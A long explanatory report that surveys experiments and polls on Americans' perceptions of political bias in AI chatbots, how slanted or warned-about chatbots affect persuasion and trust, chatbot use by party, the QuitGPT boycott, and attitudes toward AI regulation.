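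People can notice a chatbot's political lean and still accept its corrections. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* tested one bot that drew on left-leaning outlets and wrote from a left-wing perspective, and another that did the same for the right. Most participants recognised each bot's lean, but correct verdicts from either bot changed their trust in headlines. The one exception was in the study that assigned bots to participants, where trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose less when the bot seemed politically distant from the participant than when it seemed moderate.

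These participants saw a list of each bot's typical sources, such as The Guardian or Breitbart, and could judge the answers for themselves. Nobody told them that the bot's political lean was a fault. Their task was also simpler, because each headline was either true or false and the bots cited their sources. Accusing a chatbot of political bias seems to do more damage than letting people discover its lean on their own, but confirming this would require comparing the two in a single experiment.

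### Why trust fell so little

The strongest message in the Leiden experiment had a smaller effect on general trust than on any other measure in this table. Negative numbers mean lower ratings than in the control group.

| What participants rated | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive ChatGPT's arguments were | −0.31 | −0.42 to −0.21 |
| How far policymakers should use AI for information outside their expertise | −0.24 | −0.35 to −0.13 |
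| How likely they were to use ChatGPT to challenge their own economic and political opinions | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.10 |
| How much they trusted chatbots to give reliable information on topics they care about | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.04 |

The 28% loss of persuasion looks much larger than the *d* of −0.10 for trust partly because the two figures use different units. The percentage compares the lost persuasion with what the conversation achieved in the control group, while *d* is measured in standard deviations. On that scale, the effect on belief was 0.22, about twice the effect on trust.

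The rest is probably because people were asked about different things. The message was about ChatGPT's answers on political, economic and social issues. Its effect was largest when people rated the conversation they had just had, smaller for other political uses of AI, and smallest for chatbots in general on any topic they cared about. A Democrat who now suspects ChatGPT of repeating conservative economics can still trust it to explain a medical test. Some of the intervals overlap, so the order of the two middle rows may be due to chance.

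Many people also have months or years of experience with chatbots, and one paragraph of criticism is unlikely to outweigh it. The effect on trust may even have been smaller than it looked, because participants rated ChatGPT's political bias shortly before they rated their trust, which could have reminded them of the accusation.

Orchinik and Rand similarly found that their warnings cut persuasion by about half, while trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance. In the study of national labels, one kind of trust was lower but persuasion was not. So trust in AI and persuasion can change separately. Earlier research that Orchinik and Rand cite did find that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. But in the Leiden experiment, a warning reduced persuasion about as much among people who had trusted chatbots at the start as among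 those who had not.

The effect of a chatbot's apparent party on trust in AI can depend on whether the chatbot agrees with the user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Trust in AI afterwards was highest among people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. Trust was lower in the other three groups, but the gap was smallest when a chatbot from the other party disagreed, as people would expect. The gap was nearly twice as large when a chatbot from their own party disagreed.

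The disagreeing out-party chatbot did not do worst, which suggests that opposing the user's party is not enough to destroy trust. People may instead dislike a chatbot whose opinions don't fit its stated party. Kim and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. They also had no chatbot without a party for comparison, so the agreeable own-party chatbot may have raised trust above its normal level, rather than the others lowering it.

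### What one short session leaves out

DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell any participants that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so it is impossible to know whether people resist only chatbots biased against them or any chatbot they think is politically biased. A Republican might also discount a conservative chatbot because she expects it to say whatever suits her side. If so, a chatbot would have to be seen as neutral, rather than on her side, to regain its influence.

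The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Quotas kept the sample close to the US population in party, age and sex, but people who choose such work may be more comfortable with technology than others. Participants also had to finish the conversation. Outside a study, someone who thinks ChatGPT opposes her party can close it or never ask it about politics, so the experiment may understate how much influence a chatbot loses. People's stated willingness to use ChatGPT doesn't show whether they actually avoid it.

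The researchers also told the model to persuade, which few everyday conversations involve. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks with a chatbot that argued only when the topic came up naturally. A warning that reduces the effect of open persuasion by 28% might have very little effect to reduce when a chatbot argues only in this occasional way.

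It is also unknown how long the effects last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the attitude change UK adults showed after a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If every group in the Leiden experiment kept 40% of its change, the 0.34-point gap between the control group and the most strongly warned group would shrink to about 0.14. The gap could close faster if people forgot the warning sooner than the arguments. It could also widen, since voters may hear every week that AI is "woke", whereas these participants read one paragraph once.

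Even less is known about whether effects on trust last. Kim and colleagues invited all their participants to a second survey at least four weeks later, and 1,627 completed it. By then the effects on feelings toward the parties were no longer detectable, but the survey had no questions about trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand measured trust only before and after a single conversation. The small drop in trust in the Leiden experiment could have disappeared by the next day, or such drops could add up over years as people hear more accusations.

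## Slanted answers that users do not notice

Outside experiments, users are rarely warned that a chatbot's answers are slanted. Researchers had Americans talk to a deliberately partisan chatbot and then asked whether it was biased. Only 54% said yes, and many participants had already shifted their political choices toward the chatbot's side. Chatbots that are not instructed to take a side have much weaker effects. One large experiment detected no effect, and another found a small shift to the left.

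### A chatbot with a hidden side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online to discuss politics with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the statements, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers did not mention bias until afterwards.

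In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing leftover city funds among four services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, then made a final decision. The researchers expected liberals to favour education and welfare, and conservatives to favour public safety and veterans. The table shows how people changed their budgets, in percentage points, when the chatbot leaned toward the other party.

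| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget toward the other party's priorities. The slant may not have caused all of this shift, since any feedback can make people reconsider. But compared with people who had talked to the neutral model, Democrats made significantly different changes to education and veterans' services, and Republicans to education and public safety. One participant objected that schools were already underfunded, asked for more reasons to put veterans and public safety first, and then moved a tenth of the budget from education to veterans.

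The other task covered obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. About 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved in the direction of their model's slant. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support in both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model itself moved people in both parties in the liberal direction, which left little room for a larger shift. So even a neutral model can influence people who know almost nothing about a subject.

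Slant can also influence people who are not asking a chatbot for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

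People do sometimes resist a chatbot's arguments. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which also used budget decisions, liberals were more likely to reject a chatbot's case for higher spending, often citing social welfare or opposition to war.

### Whether people notice, and whether it helps

The share who called the partisan model biased was 54% in both parties. That may include people who would call any chatbot biased, so the share who detected the slant could be lower.

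Slant is hard to notice partly because it may lie mostly in emphasis. Fisher and colleagues found that all three versions of their model used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but the conservative version talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about equality and vulnerable residents. A user sees only one version, with no other to compare it to. The blind raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study had an easier job because they read two answers side by side and knew they were looking for bias.

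A polite tone may also hide disagreement. Kim and colleagues asked people whether their chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but people were worse at recognising disagreement than agreement, especially when the chatbot claimed to belong to their own party. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research suggesting that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

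Fisher and colleagues concluded that noticing the bias did not reduce its influence, but their analysis was a weak test of this. In simplified form, their equation was:

*change in opinion* = baseline + effect of liberal model + effect of conservative model + effect of noticing

The last term shows whether people who noticed the bias moved further left or right overall, not whether they moved less toward the side their model favored. Suppose the liberal model moves people two points to the left if they miss the bias and one point if they notice it, and the conservative model does the same to the right. Noticing the bias then halves the model's influence, but if the groups are equal in size, the last term is zero because the two differences cancel out.

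The same problem affects their more hopeful finding, that knowing about AI gives some protection. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less toward the conservative side on conservative-backed topics (p = 0.01). But adding AI knowledge to the equation barely changed the estimated effects of the two models, and the pattern did not appear among Republicans or on liberal-backed topics. The researchers call the result "hypothesis-generating".

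They also did not randomly assign who noticed the slant, so some participants may have called the chatbot biased because it had failed to convince them. Experiments that randomly assign warnings avoid this problem, and several have found that a warning before the conversation weakens persuasion. But a warned person can be on guard from the first message, whereas someone who notices the slant without a warning may already have accepted several of the chatbot's points. It is still unclear how much noticing the slant unaided protects people from being persuaded.

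### Chatbots that nobody told to take a side

Fisher's partisan models were following instructions, so their influence may be a poor guide to that of an ordinary chatbot. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports an experiment that tested models with and without such instructions. In it, 1,523 Americans chose whether to support or oppose proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before most of these decisions, they talked with a model for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers chose models whose survey answers were among the most liberal or most conservative of the 43 they tested. They told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

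On average, conversations moved people 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured position. Models instructed to argue produced all of this effect, moving people 10.6 points more than the others did. Models behaving naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The study was large enough for this null result to rule out a moderate effect. Before collecting data, the researchers set the smallest effect they would consider meaningful at an odds ratio of 1.25, which would turn an even split of opinion into roughly 56% to 44%. The results exclude an effect that large, but they don't exclude a shift of two or three percentage points.

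These conversations may have contained very little slant, so they don't show that people can resist slanted answers. When the model was not instructed to argue, conversations ended on its measured side 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, compared with 60% when it was arguing. The researchers also put real users' political questions to several models, and AI judges rated between 64% and 81% of each model's answers as neutral. A model that picks left-wing options in a survey may still discuss gun control quite evenly when a user asks about it.

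People who considered chatbots neutral, or who trusted them more, were not reliably easier to persuade. Party seemed to matter, since people moved about 6 points less when the model argued against their own party. The researchers had predicted no such difference and want to see it replicated. Fisher's participants, by contrast, often moved toward the other party's side, perhaps because few people know their party's position on the Lacey Act, while almost everyone knows its position on gun control.

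### Slant in accurate history

An experiment on history did find that ordinary AI output influenced people's opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a 1968 campaign by student groups that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

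Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or a default, liberal or conservative version written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher, without mentioning politics. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

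The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default GPT-4o version, 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative one. The liberal version shifted the scores of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

The default version's effect was statistically significant but very small (*d* = 0.14), equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step on the five-point scale. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error was around 0.13, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effect was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Because the comparison is with Wikipedia, the result does not show which account was more balanced.

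### Why ordinary output had an effect in one study only

The main reason is probably how much people already knew. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that Shu and colleagues chose obscure events so that they could measure the influence of the text itself. Far fewer readers have an opinion about a strike in 1919 than about gun control or taxes. Fisher's neutral model also shifted people's views on subjects they knew little about, which fits this explanation.

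The history summaries also had a more consistent slant. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give many similar events a liberal framing, even with simpler instructions. Their participants read a finished text in which the model had chosen what to emphasize, whereas people in a conversation can steer the emphasis with their own questions.

The studies also measured opinion differently. A shift from strong to mild opposition would show up on a five-point scale but not on a support-or-oppose question. Because the effect in the history experiment was so small, chance may also account for part of the difference in results.

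### Trust and warranted trust

Warranted trust means relying on answers that are accurate and balanced, and doubting the others. Polls on how much people trust chatbots can't measure this, because they don't record which answers people rely on.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 political answers, 80 balanced and 20 slanted. The table compares three hypothetical readers. A reader makes a mistake by relying on a slanted answer or rejecting a balanced one.

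| Reader | Balanced answers relied on | Slanted answers relied on | All answers relied on | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Has heard that the chatbot is biased, but can't tell which answers are | 48 | 12 | 60 | 44 |
| Notices most of the slant | 75 | 5 | 80 | 10 |

The first reader trusts the chatbot most, but the third judges it most accurately. If an advertising campaign persuaded the third reader to trust every answer, her trust would rise by a quarter and her mistakes would double, so a rise in trust is not an improvement in itself.

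Nearly half of the people who talked to the partisan models in Fisher's experiment did not call them biased, so many probably trusted them too much. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment led some people to trust ChatGPT too little. Democrats who read the poorly supported claim that it leaned right became harder to persuade of what most economists believe.

Checking a chatbot's facts is not enough to justify trusting it. Every history summary was accurate, so a reader could have looked up each date and number, found no errors, and still absorbed the slant. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell contrasts Wikipedia, which is open about how people edit its entries, with chatbots, whose development is opaque. A suspicious reader can look up who changed a Wikipedia article and why, but has no comparable way to find out why GPT-4o emphasised one part of a strike over another.

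This also makes it harder to interpret the Elon University finding that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to call the models fair. Users may have learned from experience that most answers are balanced, or they may not have noticed the slanted ones.

Orchinik and Rand argue that efforts to protect people from manipulation should make them "more discerning rather than more generally skeptical". But they instructed every model in their experiments to persuade, so it is unclear whether people who read their warning would also discount a chatbot giving a fair answer.

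## Whether belief in bias keeps people from using chatbots

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to believe that chatbots are biased against their party, but they are about as likely to use them. In February 2026, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats told Pew that they use chatbots, so belief in bias is unlikely to be keeping large numbers of Republicans from using them. The surveys could easily miss a smaller effect, and Pew's list of reasons for not using chatbots doesn't include bias.

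### Use by party and by brand

Chatbot use grew quickly while politicians were calling AI "woke". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the full results of the February survey, shows that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. The real increase may be larger because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which included those who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, which should exclude people who have given up.

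Chatbot use varies far more by age and income than by party. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. They also found that 66% of upper-income adults use them, compared with 41% of lower-income adults.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July 2026, also found almost no difference between the parties. In the past month, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI at all, while 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used it many times or almost every day. The question covered all kinds of AI, so it is a less direct measure of chatbot use than Pew's.

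These figures rule out only a large effect of belief in bias. In the Elon University survey of 2024, the share who saw bias against their own party was 22 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Suppose this belief lowers a person's chance of using a chatbot by 10 percentage points, and the parties are otherwise alike. Republican use would then be lower by:

0.22 × 10 = 2.2 points

Pew's margin of error for the difference between the parties is about 3 points, so its survey could not reliably detect a gap this small. The true gap could be as large as 4 points, which would mean that the belief lowers use by about 19 points among people who hold it. The calculation also combines opinions from 2024 with use in 2026, and the share of Republicans who see bias may have changed since then. Younger voters lean Democratic and use chatbots more, so equal use overall suggests that Republicans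 use them slightly more than Democrats of the same age, which leaves less room for belief in bias to have an effect.

Republicans could also use chatbots as much as Democrats while avoiding ChatGPT. Pew's figures for each brand make this unlikely:

| Chatbot | Share of US adults who use it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |
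| Character.ai | 3% |

If everyone who uses ChatGPT also told Pew that they use a chatbot, about 5% of adults use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Republicans, including independents who lean Republican, made up 45% of the weighted sample. Even if that entire 5% were Republicans, they would be 11% of Republicans (5 ÷ 45). Since 49% of Republicans use chatbots, at least 38% would have to use ChatGPT.

More than three quarters of Republican chatbot users use ChatGPT, and the true share is probably higher. Yet readers in both parties rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning in the first round of blind ratings. The brand figures add up to 116%, which means the average chatbot user uses more than two chatbots. A Republican who prefers Grok for politics can therefore still use ChatGPT for everything else.

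### Why non-users stay away

Pew gave 2,502 non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots and asked how much each one applied:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
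| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The survey did not list political bias among the reasons for not using chatbots. Someone who avoids ChatGPT because he thinks it is "woke" might have chosen inaccuracy, or lack of interest, which explains little. About 23% of all adults are non-users who called inaccuracy a major reason, but we can't tell from the survey how many of them were thinking of politics.

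Adding bias as a sixth reason would help, but people's stated reasons can be misleading. More than half of Pew's non-users called privacy a major reason. But in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm personal privacy and data security over the next 10 years, as did 69% of the heaviest users. Non-users may sincerely worry about their data, but many people with the same worry use AI anyway. The comparison is imperfect because Annenberg asked about AI's effects on the country.

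If Pew listed bias as a reason for not using chatbots, some non-users would probably choose it. To find out whether belief in bias had kept them away, a pollster would need to compare how many users and non-users in the same party think chatbots are biased. Even then, any difference might exist because using chatbots changes people's views of them.

Many non-users may be hard to persuade to try chatbots, whatever companies do about political bias. Of the non-users Pew surveyed, 67% said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and Gottfried and colleagues found that only 5% thought it highly likely.

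### Political questions

Belief in bias could affect political use without affecting overall use. A Republican might ask ChatGPT for recipes every day but never ask it about a Senate race, and Pew would still count her as a user.

It is hard to establish how many people ask chatbots about politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election-related information range from 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask". The lower figure comes from Pew, and the higher one from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic organisation, and the Carter Center.

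*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a figure of 8% from a mid-October Pew survey of 5,273 adults. The table compares this figure with results from Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, the Change Research poll reported by Caucus AI, Shin's survey and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

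| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults using a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections | October 2026 | 8% |
| Adults who get news from chatbots often or sometimes | August 2025 | 9% |
| Registered voters likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | May 2026 | 15% |
| Adults who got political information from a chatbot in the past week | October 2025 | about 20% |
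| Adults who get news from chatbots at all, even rarely | August 2025 | 25% |
| Adults who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | April 2026 | about 44% |

The two figures from August 2025 come from the same answers to the same question, but counting people who said "rarely" raises the estimate from 9% to 25%. Similarly, Verasight's figure is high because it includes everyone except the 56% who said "never". A figure of 40% for any past use of AI is therefore plausible alongside 8% for current use of chatbots for one set of elections.

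The topic a survey asks about also matters. Someone who asked a chatbot how tariffs work got political information, but may not think of it as information about the midterms. "AI" can also include the summaries above search results, which 60% of adults told Pew they read. Change Research found that 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, so many people may read AI-written political answers without choosing to use a chatbot.

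Reported chatbot use is lowest when surveys ask the narrowest questions. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites a Pew poll in which only 1% of adults said they turned first to chatbots for breaking news. Growth in use may also explain some of the variation between surveys, since AP-NORC found that chatbot use for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

The Change Research poll, which has the most relevant comparison by party, shows no sign of Republicans avoiding chatbots for politics. Of voters who planned to support Republicans for Congress, 17% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those who planned to support Democrats. Among Republicans, 54% said they were very unlikely to do so, compared with 60% of Democrats and 68% of independents. The poll asked about intentions in May, so it doesn't measure what people did before the November election.

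Independents' reluctance to use AI is also hard to attribute to bias against a party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 33% of independents had not used AI in the past month, a far higher share than in either party. The survey included only 157 independents, but the Change Research result was in the same direction. Independents may take less interest in both politics and AI.

People who ask chatbots about elections often seem to trust them to check claims. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere. It also reports that 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, which is only about 3% of all adults. These users may think well of chatbots because people who distrust them already use other sources, so their behaviour is weak evidence about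 the other 92% of adults.

In the Verasight poll, 63% of Americans surveyed were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to support in the midterms. Fear of bias could be one reason, but many people would probably object even if the chatbot were perfectly neutral.

The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their political opinions. But supporters of the two parties gave Change Research similar answers, which suggests that any such effect outside the experiment is small or that other differences between the parties offset it.

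### Why Republicans are warmer toward AI companies

Republicans have a higher opinion of OpenAI than Democrats do, the reverse of what would be expected if belief in left-wing bias shaped people's opinions of AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100, published in May 2026, rates the reputations of the most visible brands in America. According to Axios, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap has also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

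The wider gap does not show how much Republicans' opinion of OpenAI has improved, because the company's score could have risen by 11 points among Republicans, fallen by 11 among Democrats, or changed in both groups. Pew's results suggest that both parties' views changed, since Republicans became less doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly and Democrats became more doubtful. Republicans can also admire OpenAI as a successful company without trusting ChatGPT's answers.

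One explanation is that bias matters little for most of what people do with chatbots. Among users in Pew's February survey, 86% searched for information, 51% used chatbots for fun, 48% made or edited images or videos, and 42% sought medical advice. Only 27% got news from them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler of questions people asked Grok and ChatGPT. Political questions made up 5% to 18% of the total, and users asked for facts much more often than judgements. Someone asking for the date of an election has little reason to worry about political bias.

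If bias were irrelevant to everyday use, that would help explain why Republicans use chatbots as much as Democrats do. It would not explain why Republicans like the companies more, because the two parties should then have similar opinions of them.

Party leaders' attitudes could explain the difference, since Trump supports the AI industry. Americans' opinions shift when the presidency changes hands. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Conservatives might not be warmer toward the AI industry in a country whose government is less closely associated with it.

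Earlier in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its reputation score differed between the parties by only 1 point, whereas OpenAI scored higher among Republicans than Democrats. This fits the idea that people follow their political leaders, but Democrats may instead have admired the refusal. Republicans evidently did not turn against Anthropic in large numbers, because it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th.

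The comparison also suggests that slant is not a major influence on reputation. In the Washington Post's test, OpenAI's model gave exclusively left-leaning arguments almost twice as often as Anthropic's. If Republicans judged companies mainly by such answers, OpenAI should have done worse among Republicans, relative to Democrats, than Anthropic did.

Democrats may also have more worries about AI that are unrelated to slant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how AI would affect various parts of American life over the next 10 years. The table gives the share in each party who expected a negative effect.

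| Area | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% |

Democrats and Republicans differed most on the environment and jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 35% of Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 21% of Republicans. Democrats were also more pessimistic about the accuracy of information online, although Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots' answers. But the question about accuracy covers more than chatbots, and many people may have been thinking of fake videos.

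These worries have not stopped Democrats from using AI. The pattern is even clearer among young adults. In Pew's February survey, 48% of people under 30 expected AI to harm society, a higher share than in any older age group, yet they were the most likely to use chatbots. A group's dislike of AI is therefore a poor guide to how much the group uses it. The connection may be stronger for individuals, since 54% of non-users in Annenberg's survey expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may have made people more optimistic, or optimists may have been more willing to try it.

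The everyday-tasks explanation accounts well for equal use. Leaders' attitudes and Democrats' worries could both explain the difference in warmth, but the evidence does not show how much each contributes, because Trump returned to office and AI became a more obvious threat to jobs in the same period, between 2024 and 2026. Democrats' worries may also have grown partly because a president they oppose supports the industry. If a Democrat who favours the industry wins the presidency and Republicans then become less favourable toward AI companies, the influence of leaders will look more important. If Democrats remain worried about jobs under that president, their worries probably don't come only from party loyalty.

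### The QuitGPT boycott

The left-wing QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 was a response to political donations, so Democrats could have joined it without thinking ChatGPT's answers favoured Republicans. Even if the boycott succeeded, it would be weak evidence that belief in bias keeps people from using chatbots.

The number of people who pledge to quit also doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost. Some people sign a pledge and do nothing. Others cancel a paid subscription but keep using the free version, which costs OpenAI money without reducing the number of users. Some would have cancelled anyway, and new customers may replace those who leave.

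Even a large boycott would be hard to detect in surveys. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 44% using ChatGPT means nearly 120 million people. If one million of them stopped, the share would fall to about 43.6%, a change well within Pew's margin of error of 1.6 points. Pew's February survey would also have been too early to show most of the campaign's effect, and the 10-point rise in ChatGPT use it recorded took place over the previous year.

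Annenberg's two surveys cover a more useful period, from February–March to June–July 2026. Between them, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. It rose by 5 points in both parties, from 15% to 20% among Democrats and from 14% to 19% among Republicans. If a left-wing boycott had driven many people away from AI altogether, the increase should have been larger among Democrats.

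OpenAI could still have lost users. A Democrat who replaced ChatGPT with Claude would still count as an AI user in Annenberg's figures, and a 5-point change within each party is close to what chance could produce. Comparing records of cancelled subscriptions and active accounts with the usual rate of departures would give a much better estimate. Researchers would also have to ask former users whether they left because of the donations, the chatbot's answers or something else, such as the price.

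### Chatbots sold on their politics

Grok and Gab's Arya are alternatives for people who think mainstream chatbots are left-wing. If belief in bias strongly affected which chatbots people chose, these products should have taken many Republicans away from ChatGPT.

Grok has a substantial audience, at 8% of adults, but is far from replacing ChatGPT. Even if all its users were Republicans, it would reach about 18% of the party's supporters, less than half the minimum share who use ChatGPT. Its actual share among Republicans must be lower because some of its users are Democrats.

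Some of Grok's users choose it for reasons other than its politics, since people who already use X can ask it about a post without looking for another service. Grok's fact-checks on X attracted more Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's attracted more Democrats than Republicans. But a preference between two bots on X doesn't show that anyone has stopped using ChatGPT.

Arya's audience is harder to estimate. Pew did not ask about it, and even Character.ai, the least used chatbot on Pew's list, was used by 3% of adults. Pew asked only half its sample, about 2,500 people, about most of the chatbots. If one adult in 500 used a chatbot, a group of that size would include around five users, too few for a reliable estimate or a comparison by party. Gab's records could show how many people use Arya regularly, but only a survey of those users could show how many had stopped using a mainstream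 chatbot because they thought it was biased.

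## Perceived bias and support for AI regulation

Most Republicans and most Democrats think the US government has done too little to regulate AI, and most in both parties doubt it can do so effectively. Nobody seems to have tested whether believing chatbots are politically biased makes people want more regulation or less. Accusations of bias have still shaped federal policy. In July 2025, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality".

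### Safety rules, neutrality rules and the regulator

A poll question about "regulating AI" can combine three attitudes: support for safety rules, such as a government review of powerful models before release; support for neutrality rules, which would penalise a company whose chatbot favours one party; and confidence in whoever would enforce the rules. A Democrat might want officials to check whether new models can help someone build a weapon, but oppose any official check on the models' politics and doubt that the Trump administration would do either job well. If she told a pollster that she supports regulating AI, the pollster couldn't tell which rules she meant.

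Many Democrats want more AI regulation but doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. In June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In February, 74% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. If both figures describe the same population, at least 54% of Democrats hold both views (80 + 74 − 100). Asked in the spring whether federal or state governments should take the lead, 57% of Democrats chose the federal government, compared with 47% of Republicans.

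Support for neutrality rules is the hardest of the three to estimate, because pollsters have mostly asked about safety or about regulation in general.

### Two opposed predictions

Belief in bias could increase support for regulation, since someone who thinks ChatGPT misleads people about politics may conclude that its maker needs supervision. Trump used part of this reasoning in the 2025 order, arguing that the government must not buy biased models because ideological bias distorts the answers Americans rely on. Brookings draws a milder conclusion from its own tests and calls for a shared industry standard for measuring political bias, applied by outside evaluators.

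Belief in bias could also make people see safety rules as a cover for censorship. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, note that Republican politicians have described social media moderation as biased and a threat to free speech, so their supporters may oppose similar controls on AI. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected opposition only to controls that sound ideological, such as efforts to make answers fairer to different groups. They thought Republicans might accept controls meant to prevent harm, because conservatives value security. Belief in bias would therefore reduce support for safety rules only if people stopped believing that the rules were meant to prevent harm.

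Their surveys of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 give the censorship prediction little support. Respondents rated how important various features were in their choice of an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans rated preventing dangerous or harmful content (5.65 on average) and reducing bias (5.54) almost equally important. People who cared more about free speech rated safety measures slightly more important. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think AI output deserves the same protection as human speech.

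Supporters of the Democrats, and of the Greens in Germany, attached more importance to every feature, including accuracy, than other people did, so the party difference was not limited to features that might sound ideological. However, the survey asked what people want in a product, and someone can want a safe chatbot without wanting a law to require it. In the survey, "bias" also meant unfair treatment of groups of people, not of political parties.

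An experiment on a related subject fits the prediction that perceived bias increases demand for regulation. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that information about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns increased support for a complete halt to AI development, strict oversight of AI in elections, and putting safety before innovation. Belief in chatbot bias may have a weaker effect, because a campaign that deceives voters with AI is more obviously at fault than a company whose chatbot leaves out an argument.

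### What each party wants

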